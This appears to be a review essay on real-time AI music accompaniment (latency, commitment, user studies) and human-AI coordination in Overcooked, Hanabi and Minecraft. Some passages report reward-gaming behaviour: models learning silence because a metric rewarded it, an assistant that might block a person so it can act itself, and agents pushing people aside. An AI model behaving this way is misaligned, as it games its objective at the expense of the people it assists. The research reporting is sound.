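| ReaLchords | 48.4% | 21.0 | 62.6% | 7.5 | 46.2% | 9.8 |
| GAPT without discriminator | 47.6% | 20.8 | 54.0% | 5.7 | not tested | not tested |
| GAPT | 49.7% | 26.6 | 64.8% | 12.9 | 46.7% | 11.8 |
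| Original songs | 72.7% | 27.9 | – | – | – | – |

With fixed melodies, the discriminator restored most of the lost variety without reducing the fit. Variety also improved when the researchers repeated the training from three random starting points and when they used a different reinforcement learning algorithm. The small gain in fit over ReaLchords is within the variation between training runs. On songs that none of the chord models had trained on, GAPT's variety was 11.3, close to the songs' own 11.0. Imitation alone scored 16.4, but its fit was poor, so the extra variety probably just means that its chords were unrelated to the melody.

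With the melody model, the imitation-only model scores 28 percentage points higher on fit, the best in its column, and also has the most variety. Someone who ran only this test would conclude that reinforcement learning wasn't worth the effort.

The melody model explains this, because the researchers had trained it by reinforcement learning to fit its notes to the chords. In a separate test, they had it improvise over chords from existing songs, which couldn't respond to it, and its notes fitted 65.4% of the time. None of the accompanists beat that score, so the 65.0% that the melody model achieved with the imitation-only model needn't reflect any adaptation by that accompanist. The fixed chords provide a lower limit on fit, like the ghost partners in the piano duets.

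The melody model is also a poor stand-in for most people. A human improviser may have a tune in mind, want to change key, or be a beginner who can't adjust quickly enough. The model mainly fits its melody to whatever chords the accompanist plays, so an accompanist that doesn't adapt will still look good in simulation.

### Twelve musicians, three systems

Twelve experienced musicians then played a keyboard with each of three systems, the imitation-only model, ReaLchords and GAPT, in varying order and without knowing which was which. With each system they played a set melody, improvised with a change of key halfway through, and improvised freely while watching the upcoming chords. Each task lasted one or two minutes. The study adapted its set-up from ReaLJam. Each system fixed its chords four beats ahead, which was three seconds at the study's tempo, so none could have followed a change of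 key immediately.

After playing with each system, the musicians rated three statements from 1 to 5: that the harmony matched their melody, that the model adapted quickly to changes, and that they felt control and agency. GAPT had the highest average on all three. Its lead over ReaLchords was significant for speed of adaptation and for control and agency, but not for how well the harmony matched.

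That pattern is consistent with the measurements, since GAPT's chords fitted the musicians' melodies only half a percentage point more often than ReaLchords' did. Musicians may have felt more in control with GAPT because its chords changed when they played something new. A player can't tell whether an accompanist is listening if it plays the same two chords whatever happens, even when the chords fit. One musician said that GAPT "was listening", while another said that ReaLchords' harmony was fine but called the model "really dumb".

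The imitation-only model lost its lead with people and had the worst fit of the three. Even so, its chords fitted the musicians' melodies 45% of the time, compared with 37% for the fixed melodies, while GAPT did slightly worse with people. The musicians may have adapted their melodies to the imitation-only model, which didn't adapt to them. They may also have played simpler melodies than those in the test songs, although that should have helped GAPT as well.

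The study is weaker evidence about why GAPT did better. The ReaLchords version in this comparison was trained on one collection of songs and GAPT on three, and GAPT's training also included a separate bonus for unpredictable choices. No musician played with the version that differed from GAPT only in lacking the discriminator. The simulations show that the discriminator restores variety, but the study can't show that musicians preferred GAPT because of it. The study also had only twelve participants and nine possible comparisons (three questions for each of three pairs of systems), so a couple of results at the 5% level are encouraging but not conclusive.

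### Learning from a partner who adapts back

All the reinforcement learning described here held one side fixed, so for the chord models the melody always led. This was a reasonable place to start, because an accompanist has to be able to follow, but a fixed partner limits what the model can learn.

Suppose the accompanist plays a D major chord to suggest a move from C major to G major. A human partner might take up the suggestion and improve the next eight bars. In training, the melody is fixed in advance, so the chord earns a reward only if it happens to fit. Training therefore gives the model no incentive to signal, to play predictably when its partner is unsure, or to offer an idea and withdraw it if nobody responds. It also gives the model no practice at recognising when the other player is giving way. A model trained this way learns only to follow, so the music can easily stall when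 its partner is also waiting for a lead.

Putting an adaptive melody model into the training would be a substantial change. The teacher in ReaLchords works because the rest of the melody already exists and is available to the teacher. If the melody depends on the chords, it isn't complete until both partners have finished playing, and different chords would have led to a different melody.

The newest systems address exposure bias in other ways but keep the partner fixed. The model in *LiveBand* never receives its own earlier output. At each step it gets only the partner's music so far and some random noise, so its inputs have the same form in training as in performance. A discriminator evaluates whole stretches of accompaniment together with the music they accompany, which allows small timing errors that the model then corrects. In a listening test with 19 completed sessions, people rated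 how well its accompaniment fitted the music at 3.4 out of 5. An earlier audio system scored 2.2, the same as accompaniments taken from the wrong song, and the real accompaniments scored 4.1. But the partner's music in training came from recordings of multi-part pieces, with one part removed for the model to replace, so it did not respond to the model.

In *Live Music Diffusion Models*, Novack, Brade and colleagues (2026) also use a discriminator, and they train their model on long stretches of its own output without a reward model. This training too teaches the model to continue from its own mistakes, but it includes no second player who changes course. The model can run on a gaming laptop, and musicians have used it to transform their improvising as they play.

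*Reinforcement Learning Jazz Improvisation* (2024) comes closest to learning on both sides, but its setup is much simpler. It treats a duet as a game in which notes earn points for harmonising, and one of its strategies learns from both improvisers' playing. That strategy was still improving when the game ended, but another, which learned only what to play over the current chord, had the highest average score. The game is too simplified for us to conclude much about real duets from it.

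Wu, Brade and colleagues list training both partners together as future work, but two models that learn only from each other may develop habits that no human musician has. A more modest step would be to train the accompanist with a range of melody models, including some that adapt to it readily, some that don't adapt, and some that change key without warning. Its developers could then report the results for each kind of partner separately, so that a high score with the most adaptable partners doesn't hide failures with the others.

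## Response time, visible plans and handovers in live music systems

A simulation pauses the melody while the model computes its next chord. A live system also has to deliver each chord on time, because the pianist keeps playing during the computation.

At 120 beats per minute, a beat lasts 500 milliseconds. The chord models described so far divide it into four sixteenth notes of 125 ms each. At 150 beats per minute, a sixteenth note lasts only 100 ms. In general,

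length of a sixteenth note in ms = 15,000 / beats per minute

To respond to one sixteenth note by the start of the next, a system has to detect the note, send it to the model, compute a reply and turn the reply into sound. Large models often run on a distant server, and the round trip alone can use up the available time. Developers therefore have the model generate music in advance and store it. A slow reply then leaves no gap in the sound, but the stored music does not reflect what the pianist has played since the model generated it.

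### ReaLJam's four-beat plan

In ReaLJam, the musician plays a keyboard connected to a web page, and a chord model trained by reinforcement learning runs on a server. The two keep in time as follows:

1. The musician's first note starts a listening period, normally eight beats long, in which no chords sound. One beat before it ends, a second model that can use the whole melody so far writes chords for it. Nobody hears these chords, but they give the live model a sensible history to continue from.
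2. The web page sends the server everything both partners have played, along with the chords it already plans to play. The plan covers a period called the lookahead, which the musician can adjust and which the researchers set to four beats in their tests.
3. The server leaves the first part of the plan unchanged. This is the committed part, and the musician can set its length. The model only predicts what melody will go over it.
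4. For the rest of the plan, the adaptive part, the model predicts the melody and chooses new chords to go with it.
5. The web page replaces the old plan with the new one and sends its next request.

Most replies arrive within 100 ms, so the system can usually revise its plan every sixteenth note, even at 150 beats per minute. When a reply takes longer, the web page keeps playing the plan it has. With a four-beat plan at 120 beats per minute, the music would stop only if the server took more than two seconds to reply.

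As the planned chords fall down the musician's screen, the committed ones look solid and the others semi-transparent.

Scarlatos and colleagues tested commitments of up to four beats, the same length as the lookahead. With a four-beat commitment, the model can add chords only at the end of the plan, and it fixes each one two seconds before it sounds. If the pianist moves from C major to F sharp major, the model keeps playing chords for the old key for at least two more seconds. She can see these chords on the display and avoid a clash by staying in C major for another bar, but then the display has mainly helped her adapt to the model. With no commitment, the model can change a chord an eighth to a quarter of a second after the note that prompted the change, but the chords on the screen are then only a forecast.

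### What six musicians preferred

Six musicians with experience improvising each spent an hour using ReaLJam on a video call. They first played a 45-second take with the standard settings, which included visible chords, a metronome and a four-beat commitment. They then played eight more takes, each meant to change one setting, and compared each with the first. For a final take, they could choose any settings.

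Participants rated their enjoyment at 4.3 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, but rated both their sense of control and the model's adaptation to their melody at only 2.7. The researchers had asked them to think of the system at its best, so the control rating probably overstates how much control they usually felt.

Two of the settings bear directly on the choice between a stable plan and a fresh response. Counting the individual answers gives:

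| Which take was better? | Chords shown | Chords hidden | No difference | Nothing committed | Four beats committed | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More musically interesting | 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Model adapted better | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Felt more in control | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Enjoyed more | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Five of the six players found the music more interesting when they couldn't see the chords, yet five chose to see them in the final take. Scarlatos and colleagues suggest that hidden chords were more interesting because they were surprising, while visible chords were easier to play with. One player had trouble fitting a melody to hidden chords, and another hardly looked at the screen. For the final take, three players chose no commitment, one chose two beats and two chose four beats.

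Faster adaptation did not reliably make people feel in control. The player who said that the model would "step on your toes" when it committed to nothing in advance still felt more in control in that setting, but enjoyed it less. Another player liked getting chords "just in time" and thought the model adapted better, but felt less in control. A system that responds at once may also be harder to predict, and people seem to need some responsiveness and some predictability.

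Six people are too few to settle which settings are better. If they had answered at random, a split of five to one or wider would have occurred 22% of the time, and the study made 32 such comparisons. Scarlatos and colleagues conclude that the best settings depend heavily on the person. That is plausible, but each answer compares two short improvisations, so some of the disagreement may come from one take happening to go well. A player would have to pick the same setting several times to show a lasting preference.

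The clearest preference was against the model trained only by imitation, which nobody chose for the final take. To keep this model from playing erratically, the researchers had to run it with no commitment, so even that comparison varied both training and commitment.

The study is better evidence of what the system can do. It showed that musicians could play in time with a large model on a server, and the recordings revealed faults that aren't a matter of taste. The first chord almost always clashed with the melody unless there was a listening period, in which case it almost always fitted. When the model wasn't committed to any of its planned chords, the chords often changed rapidly and unnaturally as it revised the plan.

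### StreamMUSE and the cost of a late reply

ReaLJam's web page sends a new request whenever the last reply arrives, and the musician chooses how far ahead each reply plans. In *Real-Time Language Model Jamming*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) worked out how to choose the time between requests and the length of each reply. Their system, StreamMUSE, generates accompaniments with up to four notes starting at once. It sends requests at a fixed interval, and each reply covers more time than the interval, so the system can play the end of one reply if the next is late.

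Suppose the tempo is 120 beats per minute, the system sends a request every two sixteenth notes, and each reply covers five. A reply takes one and a half sixteenth notes, or 188 ms, to arrive. Numbering the sixteenth notes from 0:

| Request | Sent at the start of | Reply covers | Reply arrives | Played if all goes well | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | note 2 | notes 2–6 | halfway through note 3 | notes 4 and 5 | note 6 |
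| Second | note 4 | notes 4–8 | halfway through note 5 | notes 6 and 7 | note 8 |
| Third | note 6 | notes 6–10 | halfway through note 7 | notes 8 and 9 | note 10 |

The first two notes of every reply arrive too late to use. If the third reply is late, the system plays note 8 from the second reply's backup, then falls silent at note 9 if the reply still hasn't arrived.

The backup is also less responsive to the player. When the system plays note 4, it is missing the last 250 ms of melody before that note. The gap is 375 ms for note 5 and 500 ms for the backup at note 8.

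Zheng and colleagues express the limits as two rules. Let R be the time within which 95% of replies arrive, rounded up to whole sixteenth notes. Then

interval between requests ≥ R

length of each reply ≥ interval + R

The first rule stops requests from piling up, and the second prevents gaps. Together they require each reply to cover at least twice the time it takes to arrive. A delay of 240 ms rounds up to two sixteenth notes at 120 beats per minute and three at 150, so the minimum reply length rises from four sixteenth notes to six. Longer replies also take longer to generate, so above some tempo no reply length satisfies both rules.

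The researchers tested StreamMUSE on 64 existing pieces with three hardware setups. In the first, one computer did everything. In the second, a laptop connected by Wi-Fi to a PC, and in the third, the laptop connected to a more powerful cloud server. The table gives the share of sixteenth notes for which the system had some accompaniment ready at 120 beats per minute. Intervals and lengths are in sixteenth notes.

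| Interval, length | Same computer | PC over Wi-Fi | Cloud server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 99.5% | 38.1% | 1.2% |
| 2, 5 | 97.8% | 95.4% | 86.8% |
| 4, 9 | 95.1% | 77.8% | 93.8% |
| 4, 15 | 95.0% | 28.3% | 98.9% |

The best setting on one computer was useless with the cloud server, because each reply arrived after its last note was due. The cloud server did best with the longest replies, which the slower PC could not generate in time. Zheng and colleagues recommend keeping both numbers as small as the equipment allows.

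Surprisingly, older plans hardly affected the harmony. Zheng and colleagues measured how often the melody had at least one consonant accompaniment note beneath it. Excluding moments with no accompaniment, the share was 81% to 86% for all four settings on the single computer, and the shortest and longest replies did equally well. Gaps in the accompaniment caused most of the loss of harmony in the worse setups.

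This is weak evidence that a musician wouldn't mind an older plan. The measure is lenient, since three different notes chosen at random would include a consonant one about 91% of the time. The melodies were also fixed, and a plan made half a second ago still fits a pop tune that continues as expected. A sudden change of key would be a much harder test.

Another measure, which estimates how statistically natural the music is, had its best value with the cloud server that gave the shortest replies, where the system had almost nothing to play. The measure therefore rewarded silence, as the harmony score did when ReaLchords learned to stop playing.

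Delays can also make the model continue music that nobody heard. When StreamMUSE plays a backup, the server still stores the notes it has just generated as the accompaniment's history, and its next reply may build on them. ReaLJam avoids this because its web page sends the full history of what the musician heard with every request. StreamMUSE sends only the newest melody notes, which reduces the data sent but allows the server's history to differ from what the musician heard.

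### Chunks of two seconds

Generating sound takes far more computation than generating notes. *Live Music Models* (2025), by the Lyria Team at Google DeepMind, describes Magenta RealTime, which must generate 400 units of compressed sound for every second of music. To keep up, it generates two-second chunks, each based on the previous ten seconds. The user steers it mainly with text, such as the name of a style or instrument.

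A user who changes an instruction just after a chunk has begun must wait for the next chunk. *DEMON* (2026) notes that a related model, Lyria RealTime, has the same limit and doesn't revise music it has committed. At 120 beats per minute, a two-second chunk lasts one four-beat bar, so the user waits about as long as with ReaLJam's longest commitment, but without seeing what is coming.

The Lyria Team also tried steering the model with live playing, by mixing the musician's sound into the ten seconds of recent music from which the model continues. Delays in the set-up added up to several seconds, so only about seven of the ten seconds could include the musician. In one mode, the musician's part was missing from the last few seconds, which weakened its effect because the latest music influences the model most. In the other, the system filled the gap with what the musician had played in the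 previous repetition of a loop. That worked better, but only for music that repeats at a steady tempo, and the musician had to plan a whole loop ahead. Some musicians who tried this found it inspiring, and others found it too unpredictable.

Five music enthusiasts tried Lyria RealTime for about 20 minutes each, steering it with text and sliders. One compared it to improvising with other people. Another said he had good control when creating the first sound but much less when refining it, because a new instruction could suddenly "take over the track". Melodies he liked also disappeared and he could not get them back, so responsiveness alone would not have given him the control he lacked.

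In June 2026, Google's Magenta team released Magenta RealTime 2, which works in steps of 40 ms and runs on a laptop. It responds to a change of control in about 200 ms, down from about three seconds. Most of the remaining delay comes from turning the output into sound and from buffers in audio equipment. The delay is still longer than a sixteenth note at 120 beats per minute, and the team found it impractical to play drum hits directly through the model. The new version can also follow notes from a keyboard, and in one mode the musician chooses the pitches while the model controls when they start. This makes it a responsive instrument, but the team lists jamming with a musician's live sound as future work.

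### Playing ahead of what the model has heard

An accompaniment system that works from live audio has to start each passage before the musician plays the part it will accompany. In *Streaming Generation for Music Accompaniment*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters by training models with different gaps between the last audio they received and the first audio they produced.

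On a scale of how well an accompaniment fits the music, accompaniments from the wrong song score 0 and the originals score 100. A model that had to play 100 ms ahead of what it had heard scored 21, and one with no gap scored 32. One that could hear 100 ms into the future, which is impossible live, scored 53. Hearing 200 ms more of the music therefore more than doubled the score.

The researchers then gave the models music from an unrelated song. If a model had to play 200 ms or more ahead, its score hardly changed, so it was continuing its own part and largely not responding to the other players. A musician performing with it would be much like the pianists who played with ghost recordings. Generating longer chunks made the fit even worse for models that had to play ahead, because more of each chunk came after the last music the model had received.

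The earlier model's failure was not an unavoidable result of delay, because the later system *LiveBand* does much better under the same restriction. It plays 93 ms ahead and scored 65.1 for fit on recorded music, compared with 65.2 for the original parts. It still scored 64.3 when it had to play a second ahead. The earlier model scored 59.7 in the same test, even with no gap. The main difference is that *LiveBand* trained with a discriminator.

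However, the recordings in this test didn't respond to the accompanist. Better training can improve a model's guesses about where familiar music is going, but it can't give the model advance knowledge of a key change that the pianist has only just thought of. If *LiveBand* were working a second ahead, it would still play at least one second of music meant for the old key after the change. Neither study tested its models with live players.

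On a high-end gaming graphics card, *LiveBand* takes about 44 ms on average to generate and decode each 93 ms step, down from 84 ms before the code was optimised. These times exclude the delay added by the microphone, sound card and speakers, which matters a good deal, as Magenta RealTime 2 shows.

At 120 beats per minute, the next table compares how soon each system's output can reflect what the musician does. The figures for ReaLJam, StreamMUSE and *LiveBand* follow from those systems' settings, and the Magenta figures come from its developers.

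| System | Musician supplies | Time before the output can change |
|---|---|---|
| ReaLJam, four beats committed | Melody notes | Just over 2 s |
| ReaLJam, nothing committed | Melody notes | 0.13–0.25 s |
| StreamMUSE, settings in the example | Melody notes | 0.25–0.5 s |
| Magenta RealTime | Text or recorded sound | 2–3 s |
| Magenta RealTime, with live playing | Live sound | Several seconds |
| Magenta RealTime 2 | Notes, text or recorded sound | About 0.2 s |
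| *LiveBand* | Live sound | 0.09–0.19 s, plus audio equipment |

A short response time here means only that the output could change quickly. The earlier accompaniment model received new sound every 20 ms but made little use of it.

### Handing over with a pedal

When the partners take turns, the model has to respond quickly only when the turn changes. *The Ghost in the Keys* (Bradshaw, Spangher and colleagues, 2025) describes Aria-Duet, a system in which a pianist and a model share a Disklavier, an acoustic piano that can record a performance and move its own keys. The pianist plays, then presses the left pedal, and the model continues the music until the pianist presses the pedal again.

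At first, the model took one to two seconds to process the pianist's music after the pedal went down. Bradshaw and colleagues removed nearly all of this delay by having the system process the music in small pieces while the pianist was still playing.

The model cannot continue the music until every note has a length, including notes the pianist is still holding when they press the pedal. Cutting those notes off at the pedal press often made the model generate short, abrupt phrases, so the system estimates how long they would have lasted. This adds 100 to 200 ms, which the researchers accept for a smoother transition.

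The piano itself adds delay, because its hammers take different times to sound loud and soft notes. The Disklavier normally handles this by delaying everything by 500 ms. Aria-Duet instead sends each note early, by an amount that depends on its loudness, and drops notes that are too late to play.

In Aria-Duet, the pianist controls when the lead changes with a pedal. This avoids the problems of LuminAI, whose dancers had to work out when the virtual dancer had started leading, and of the drumming robot Haile, which could mistake quiet playing for an invitation. However, the pianist presumably can't also use the pedal to soften the sound.

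The pianist has less control over what the model plays. Once it starts, she can stop it but can't steer it. Classically trained pianists who tried an early version chose when to hand over to the model, but when they played the opening of a famous theme as a starting point for something else, it often completed the theme instead. Bradshaw and colleagues reduced the problem by training the model further on a collection with duplicate performances removed. They report that pianists enjoyed the system, but they did not run a formal user study, and their musical analysis covers a three-minute demonstration with eight pieces.

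A similar pedal might help an accompanist that plays at the same time as the musician. If the pianist pressed it four beats before changing key, even a system that commits four beats ahead could change with her, provided she could also tell it which key she wanted. She would have to plan ahead, which would suit some improvisers better than others.

### Speech models that listen while talking

Speech models that listen while they talk probably face a similar trade-off. Scarlatos and colleagues name spoken conversation as another task that needs anticipation and close timing, and Zheng and colleagues compare the short steps of their music system to syllables, but neither group tested a speech model. If a voice assistant had already committed to two seconds of speech when someone interrupted, it would talk over them for two seconds. Committing to less would let it stop sooner, but it might also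 break off whenever the listener said "yes" or coughed. Speech does allow more waiting than music, since a live translator can be useful while a few words behind the speaker, but an accompanist has to play in time. People also mostly take turns in conversation, so a speech model can often wait to hear what someone says before it answers.

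## Experiments with AI partners in games and shared drawing

Two improvisers may disagree about whether their duet was any good, but two people playing a cooperative game get a score. Researchers who pair people with AI partners in such games can therefore check whether the partners that help people score well are also the ones they like. The drawback is that a game usually fixes what the players are trying to do, while improvisers decide that as they go. The tasks in these experiments share different parts of joint improvisation:

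| Task | Do both partners act at once? | Is the goal fixed beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking soup in Overcooked | Yes | Yes |
| Playing cards in Hanabi | No, they alternate | Yes |
| Building a house in Minecraft | Yes | Yes, but only the person knows it |
| Designing a Mario level | No, they alternate | No |
| Drawing on a shared canvas | Sometimes | Usually not |

In Overcooked and Minecraft building, partners act in real time, as in joint improvisation, but they improvise only how to reach a set goal. Level design is improvised, but without time pressure. Hanabi players take turns and don't improvise, though studies of Hanabi have produced the clearest evidence on predictability. Only shared drawing is sometimes both improvised and done in real time, and researchers have tested it least.

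### Why agents trained with copies of themselves fail

In the video game Overcooked, two cooks share a cramped kitchen. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simple version for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it on a plate and serve it for 20 points, as many times as they can. Both cooks can move at every step, and they can communicate only through their actions.

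The obvious way to train an AI cook is self-play, in which it practises with copies of itself. This worked very well for competitive games such as Go, where an opponent who does something unexpected has usually made a mistake, which only helps the AI. In a cooperative game, an unexpected move by the partner can ruin the plan. Suppose one plan earns 8 points if the partner plays the expected part and 1 point otherwise, while a safer plan earns 5 whatever the partner does. If the partner plays the expected part with probability q, the ambitious plan is worth

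8q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 7q

This is more than 5 only if q is above 4/7, or about 57%. A copy of the agent nearly always plays the expected part, so an agent trained by self-play learns the ambitious plan. With a stranger who plays that part half the time, the plan is worth only 4.5.

Self-play also produces arbitrary habits. One kitchen is a ring, and the cooks can walk round it clockwise or anticlockwise as long as they agree. The self-trained agents had usually adapted to one direction for each part of the job, while people had no such preference. Carroll and colleagues noticed that these agents kept colliding with people until the person gave way. The agents thus took over the choice of direction, though nobody designed them to. The score only partly reflects this, because soup deliveries resume once the person gives way.

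As an alternative, the researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen. They trained a model to imitate the players in half of these games, then used reinforcement learning to train an agent with that model as its partner. They trained a second model on the other half to stand in for a person in the simulated tests. Sixty people each played in five kitchens with one of three agents: the self-play agent, one trained among a population of other AI agents, or the one trained with the first human model. The agent trained with the human model scored best in three kitchens and about as well as the better of the other agents in the remaining two.

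Its advantage over the self-trained agents was smaller with people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around them, for instance by staying out of a corner that an agent kept crossing. The simulated human couldn't learn to do that. In the tests of chord models, by contrast, the simulated melody partner adapted to the accompanist more readily than real musicians did. A simulation can therefore make an inflexible partner look worse or better than it is with people, depending on how much the simulated human adapts.

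The agent trained with the human model also seemed to switch roles depending on what it was carrying. It kept to the shorter route when carrying a plate to collect soup, even if a person was in the way, but when carrying onions it tended to go whichever way round the person had chosen. The researchers offer this only as speculation from watching the games. The division makes sense, since a delay matters more when a finished soup is ready to collect.

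### Training with varied partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained a cooking agent to adapt to different partners without using recordings of people. They first trained 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random start so that the agents could pick up different habits. They kept three versions of each (untrained, half-trained and fully trained) to represent different skill levels. They then froze all 96 versions and trained a new agent to cook well with any of them. Because the frozen partners could no longer learn, the new agent had to adapt to them. The researchers call this method Fictitious Co-Play.

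Training with partners of varied skill was essential. With a model of human play as its partner, the new agent delivered 10.6 soups per game, while a version trained only with fully trained partners delivered 4.7. With untrained partners, the scores were 8.6 and 1.0. An untrained partner does almost nothing useful, so the score of 8.6 mostly shows that the agent can do the whole job while its partner gets in the way. That is helpful with a beginner, but it isn't evidence that the agent shares the work well.

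The test with people was more convincing. Each of 114 participants played 20 one-minute games with various agents and said after every second game which of the last two partners they preferred. The agent trained with varied partners had the highest scores overall, and people preferred it to each of the alternatives, though only narrowly to an agent trained with a model of human play (p = 0.047). Scores don't fully explain the preferences, because people clearly preferred the agent trained with the human model to one trained in a population of AI agents, even though the two scored about the same with people.

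One player noticed that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me", while others got stuck until the player moved. The same player liked partners that chose one job and stuck to it, which left the other job free. These comments suggest that people want a partner that gives way in the corridor but doesn't keep switching jobs. The musicians who tested ReaLJam were similarly torn between a model that responded at once and one that kept to its displayed plan.

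This is the best available evidence that training a musical accompanist with a range of melody partners would be worthwhile, but the accompanist might need a great many. Strouse and colleagues found that adding partners beyond 32 brought little benefit in these kitchens, but warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large number.

Later work has tried to choose training partners more carefully. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trains an agent with partners chosen for their mutually incompatible habits. In the ring kitchen, people scored higher with this agent than with an expert human partner, with whom they averaged 3.25, but the difference was barely significant and applies to only one layout. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) instead fits a generative model to simulated or human play and uses it to generate new training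 partners.

An agent's training partners may vary in skill and habit but all want the same thing. An agent rewarded only for making onion soup might keep filling the pots with onions when a human partner wants to cook tomato soup. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a fixed reward, and that it may produce poor partners if the reward doesn't match how people approach the task. One possible remedy is to vary the reward, as *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) does in the first stage of training, where picking up an onion can earn points, lose them or make no difference. Similarly, an AI accompanist trained only on melodies from conventional pop songs wouldn't be prepared for a pianist who wants the harmony to clash, even if it had practiced with both better and worse players of those songs.

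### Hanabi and the partner people couldn't read

In the card game Hanabi, players can see their partner's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint. Hints are limited, and each one points out all the cards of one colour or one number in the partner's hand. Together the players try to build five piles in order, for a maximum of 25 points. A hint contains little information by itself, so good players also consider why their partner gave it.

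Agents trained by self-play often turn hints into a private code. Carroll and colleagues cite agents that learned to use a hint of "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was safe to play. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports that learning agents from separate training runs scored only slightly more than zero together. Average scores from several studies show the same pattern:

| Learned agent | With a copy of itself | With other AI agents | With people |
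|---|---|---|---|
| ACHA | 22.7 | 1.0 | – |
| SAD | 24.0 | 3.0 | – |
| SAD with an extra training task | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

The studies used different conditions, so small differences between their results mean little. The third row is the most instructive because its agent could play well with other AI agents but still did badly with people.

The figures come from *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), in which Siu, Peña and colleagues then tested whether people liked the best of these agents. The agent's training method, Other-Play, discourages codes that depend on arbitrary labels such as colours. Twenty-nine people each played three games with this agent and three with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules. They didn't know which was which. The researchers expected people to prefer the learned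 agent and to score higher with it.

Scores with SmartBot and Other-Play didn't differ significantly, but people strongly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better, felt better understood by it and even thought it was the better player. Three people reached 24 points with Other-Play, and all three gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and only 35 with SmartBot.

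Experienced players objected most to Other-Play, rating it much lower than novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which they can't do when their partner follows unfamiliar conventions. One participant complained about a wasted hint: "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Others found Other-Play undemanding because they had stopped trying to cooperate with it, so a low effort rating doesn't necessarily mean the AI was a good partner.

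A larger experiment shows that people don't object to learned partners as such. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, had 241 people play with two agents each from a set of eight. Agents trained by off-belief learning were among the most highly rated. This method starts from a player who acts only on what the game reveals and doesn't read private meanings into a partner's moves. SmartBot and Other-Play received similar ratings. The paper describes this as agreeing with the 2021 study, but participants in that study clearly preferred SmartBot. Most of them were experienced players, which may explain the difference.

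When an agent that played at random is excluded, the game score correlated with people's ratings of teamwork at only 0.20, accounting for about 4% of the variation in ratings. Obviously bad moves, such as discarding a card already known to be playable, were associated with much lower ratings. The researchers estimate that each additional percentage point of these discards lowers the rating by nine points out of 35. But the rate ranged only from about 0% to 0.5% among the seven remaining agents, so a one-point increase is larger than any difference between them. Most of the measures also have a single value per agent, so these correlations rest on seven agents, however many people took part.

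*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) describes an experiment that, unlike the previous two, included a human partner for comparison. Its 94 participants played Hanabi with a person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent, as part of a project to develop questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems.

People seem to want AI partners to make moves whose reasons they can work out, which is close to the legibility that roboticists try to give a robot's movements. Hanabi might suggest that partners should be as predictable as possible, but in the 2025 study, agents with more varied actions tended to receive higher ratings. Musicians also disliked the chord model that kept alternating between two chords, though it was very easy to predict. An accompanist that suited this preference would change chords often, but at moments when the player can hear why.

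Siu and colleagues suggest training agents either to avoid moves that look like mistakes, even when those moves would help later, or to explain them beforehand. This seems right for Hanabi, but in improvisation it could remove the surprises that some musicians want from a machine.

### Assistance games and building in Minecraft

In Overcooked and Hanabi, the AI partner's training includes the goal. An assistance game is a model of the more common situation in which only the person knows it. Let s be the current state of the task and θ the person's goal. At each step the person chooses an action a_H and the assistant chooses an action a_R:

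person's choice depends on s and θ

assistant's choice depends on the history of states and actions, but not on θ

Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), and the aim is to maximise the expected value of

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The assistant's reward depends on a goal it can't observe, so it does best by treating what the person does as evidence about that goal.

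Suppose a person is building a wall, and the assistant's estimate is 50% that she wants an extra row on top. A correct block earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. If the assistant starts on the extra row now, it can expect 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 points per block. It could instead wait for her next move. Say that she would place a block on top 60% of the time if she wanted the row, and 5% of the time, by accident, if she didn't. If she does place one, the probability that she wants the row rises to

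0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05) = 92%

and each further block is worth 0.92 − 0.08, or about 0.85 points. The chance of seeing that move is 32.5%, so if ten blocks would remain, waiting is worth about 0.325 × 8.5 = 2.75 points, compared with nothing for going ahead.

An accompanist can't wait so easily, because silence is also a musical choice. It can instead look for something useful to do that doesn't depend on the answer. In Minecraft, it can dig the foundation, which requires little knowledge of the design. In the key change from C major to G major, it might play a chord that belongs to both keys.

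Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, applied the idea to building houses in Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks. The person sees a transparent blueprint of the house and the assistant doesn't. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than twenty. The reward for each step is

blocks still to place or break before the step − blocks still to place or break after it

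(the paper prints the subtraction the other way round, although it states that a correct action earns 1 point).

A standard reinforcement learning method failed because most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing, much as ReaLchords learned to stay silent. The researchers then tried to encourage the assistant to contribute by rewarding it only for its own blocks. This made it slightly more active, but they warn that such an assistant might learn to stop the person from placing blocks so that it could place them itself.

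AssistanceZero separates prediction from choosing actions. One part of a neural network predicts which block belongs in each position, and another predicts what the person will do next. The program then uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of actions and estimate how each would turn out. With a simulated person, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper built about 3% and saved only four actions.

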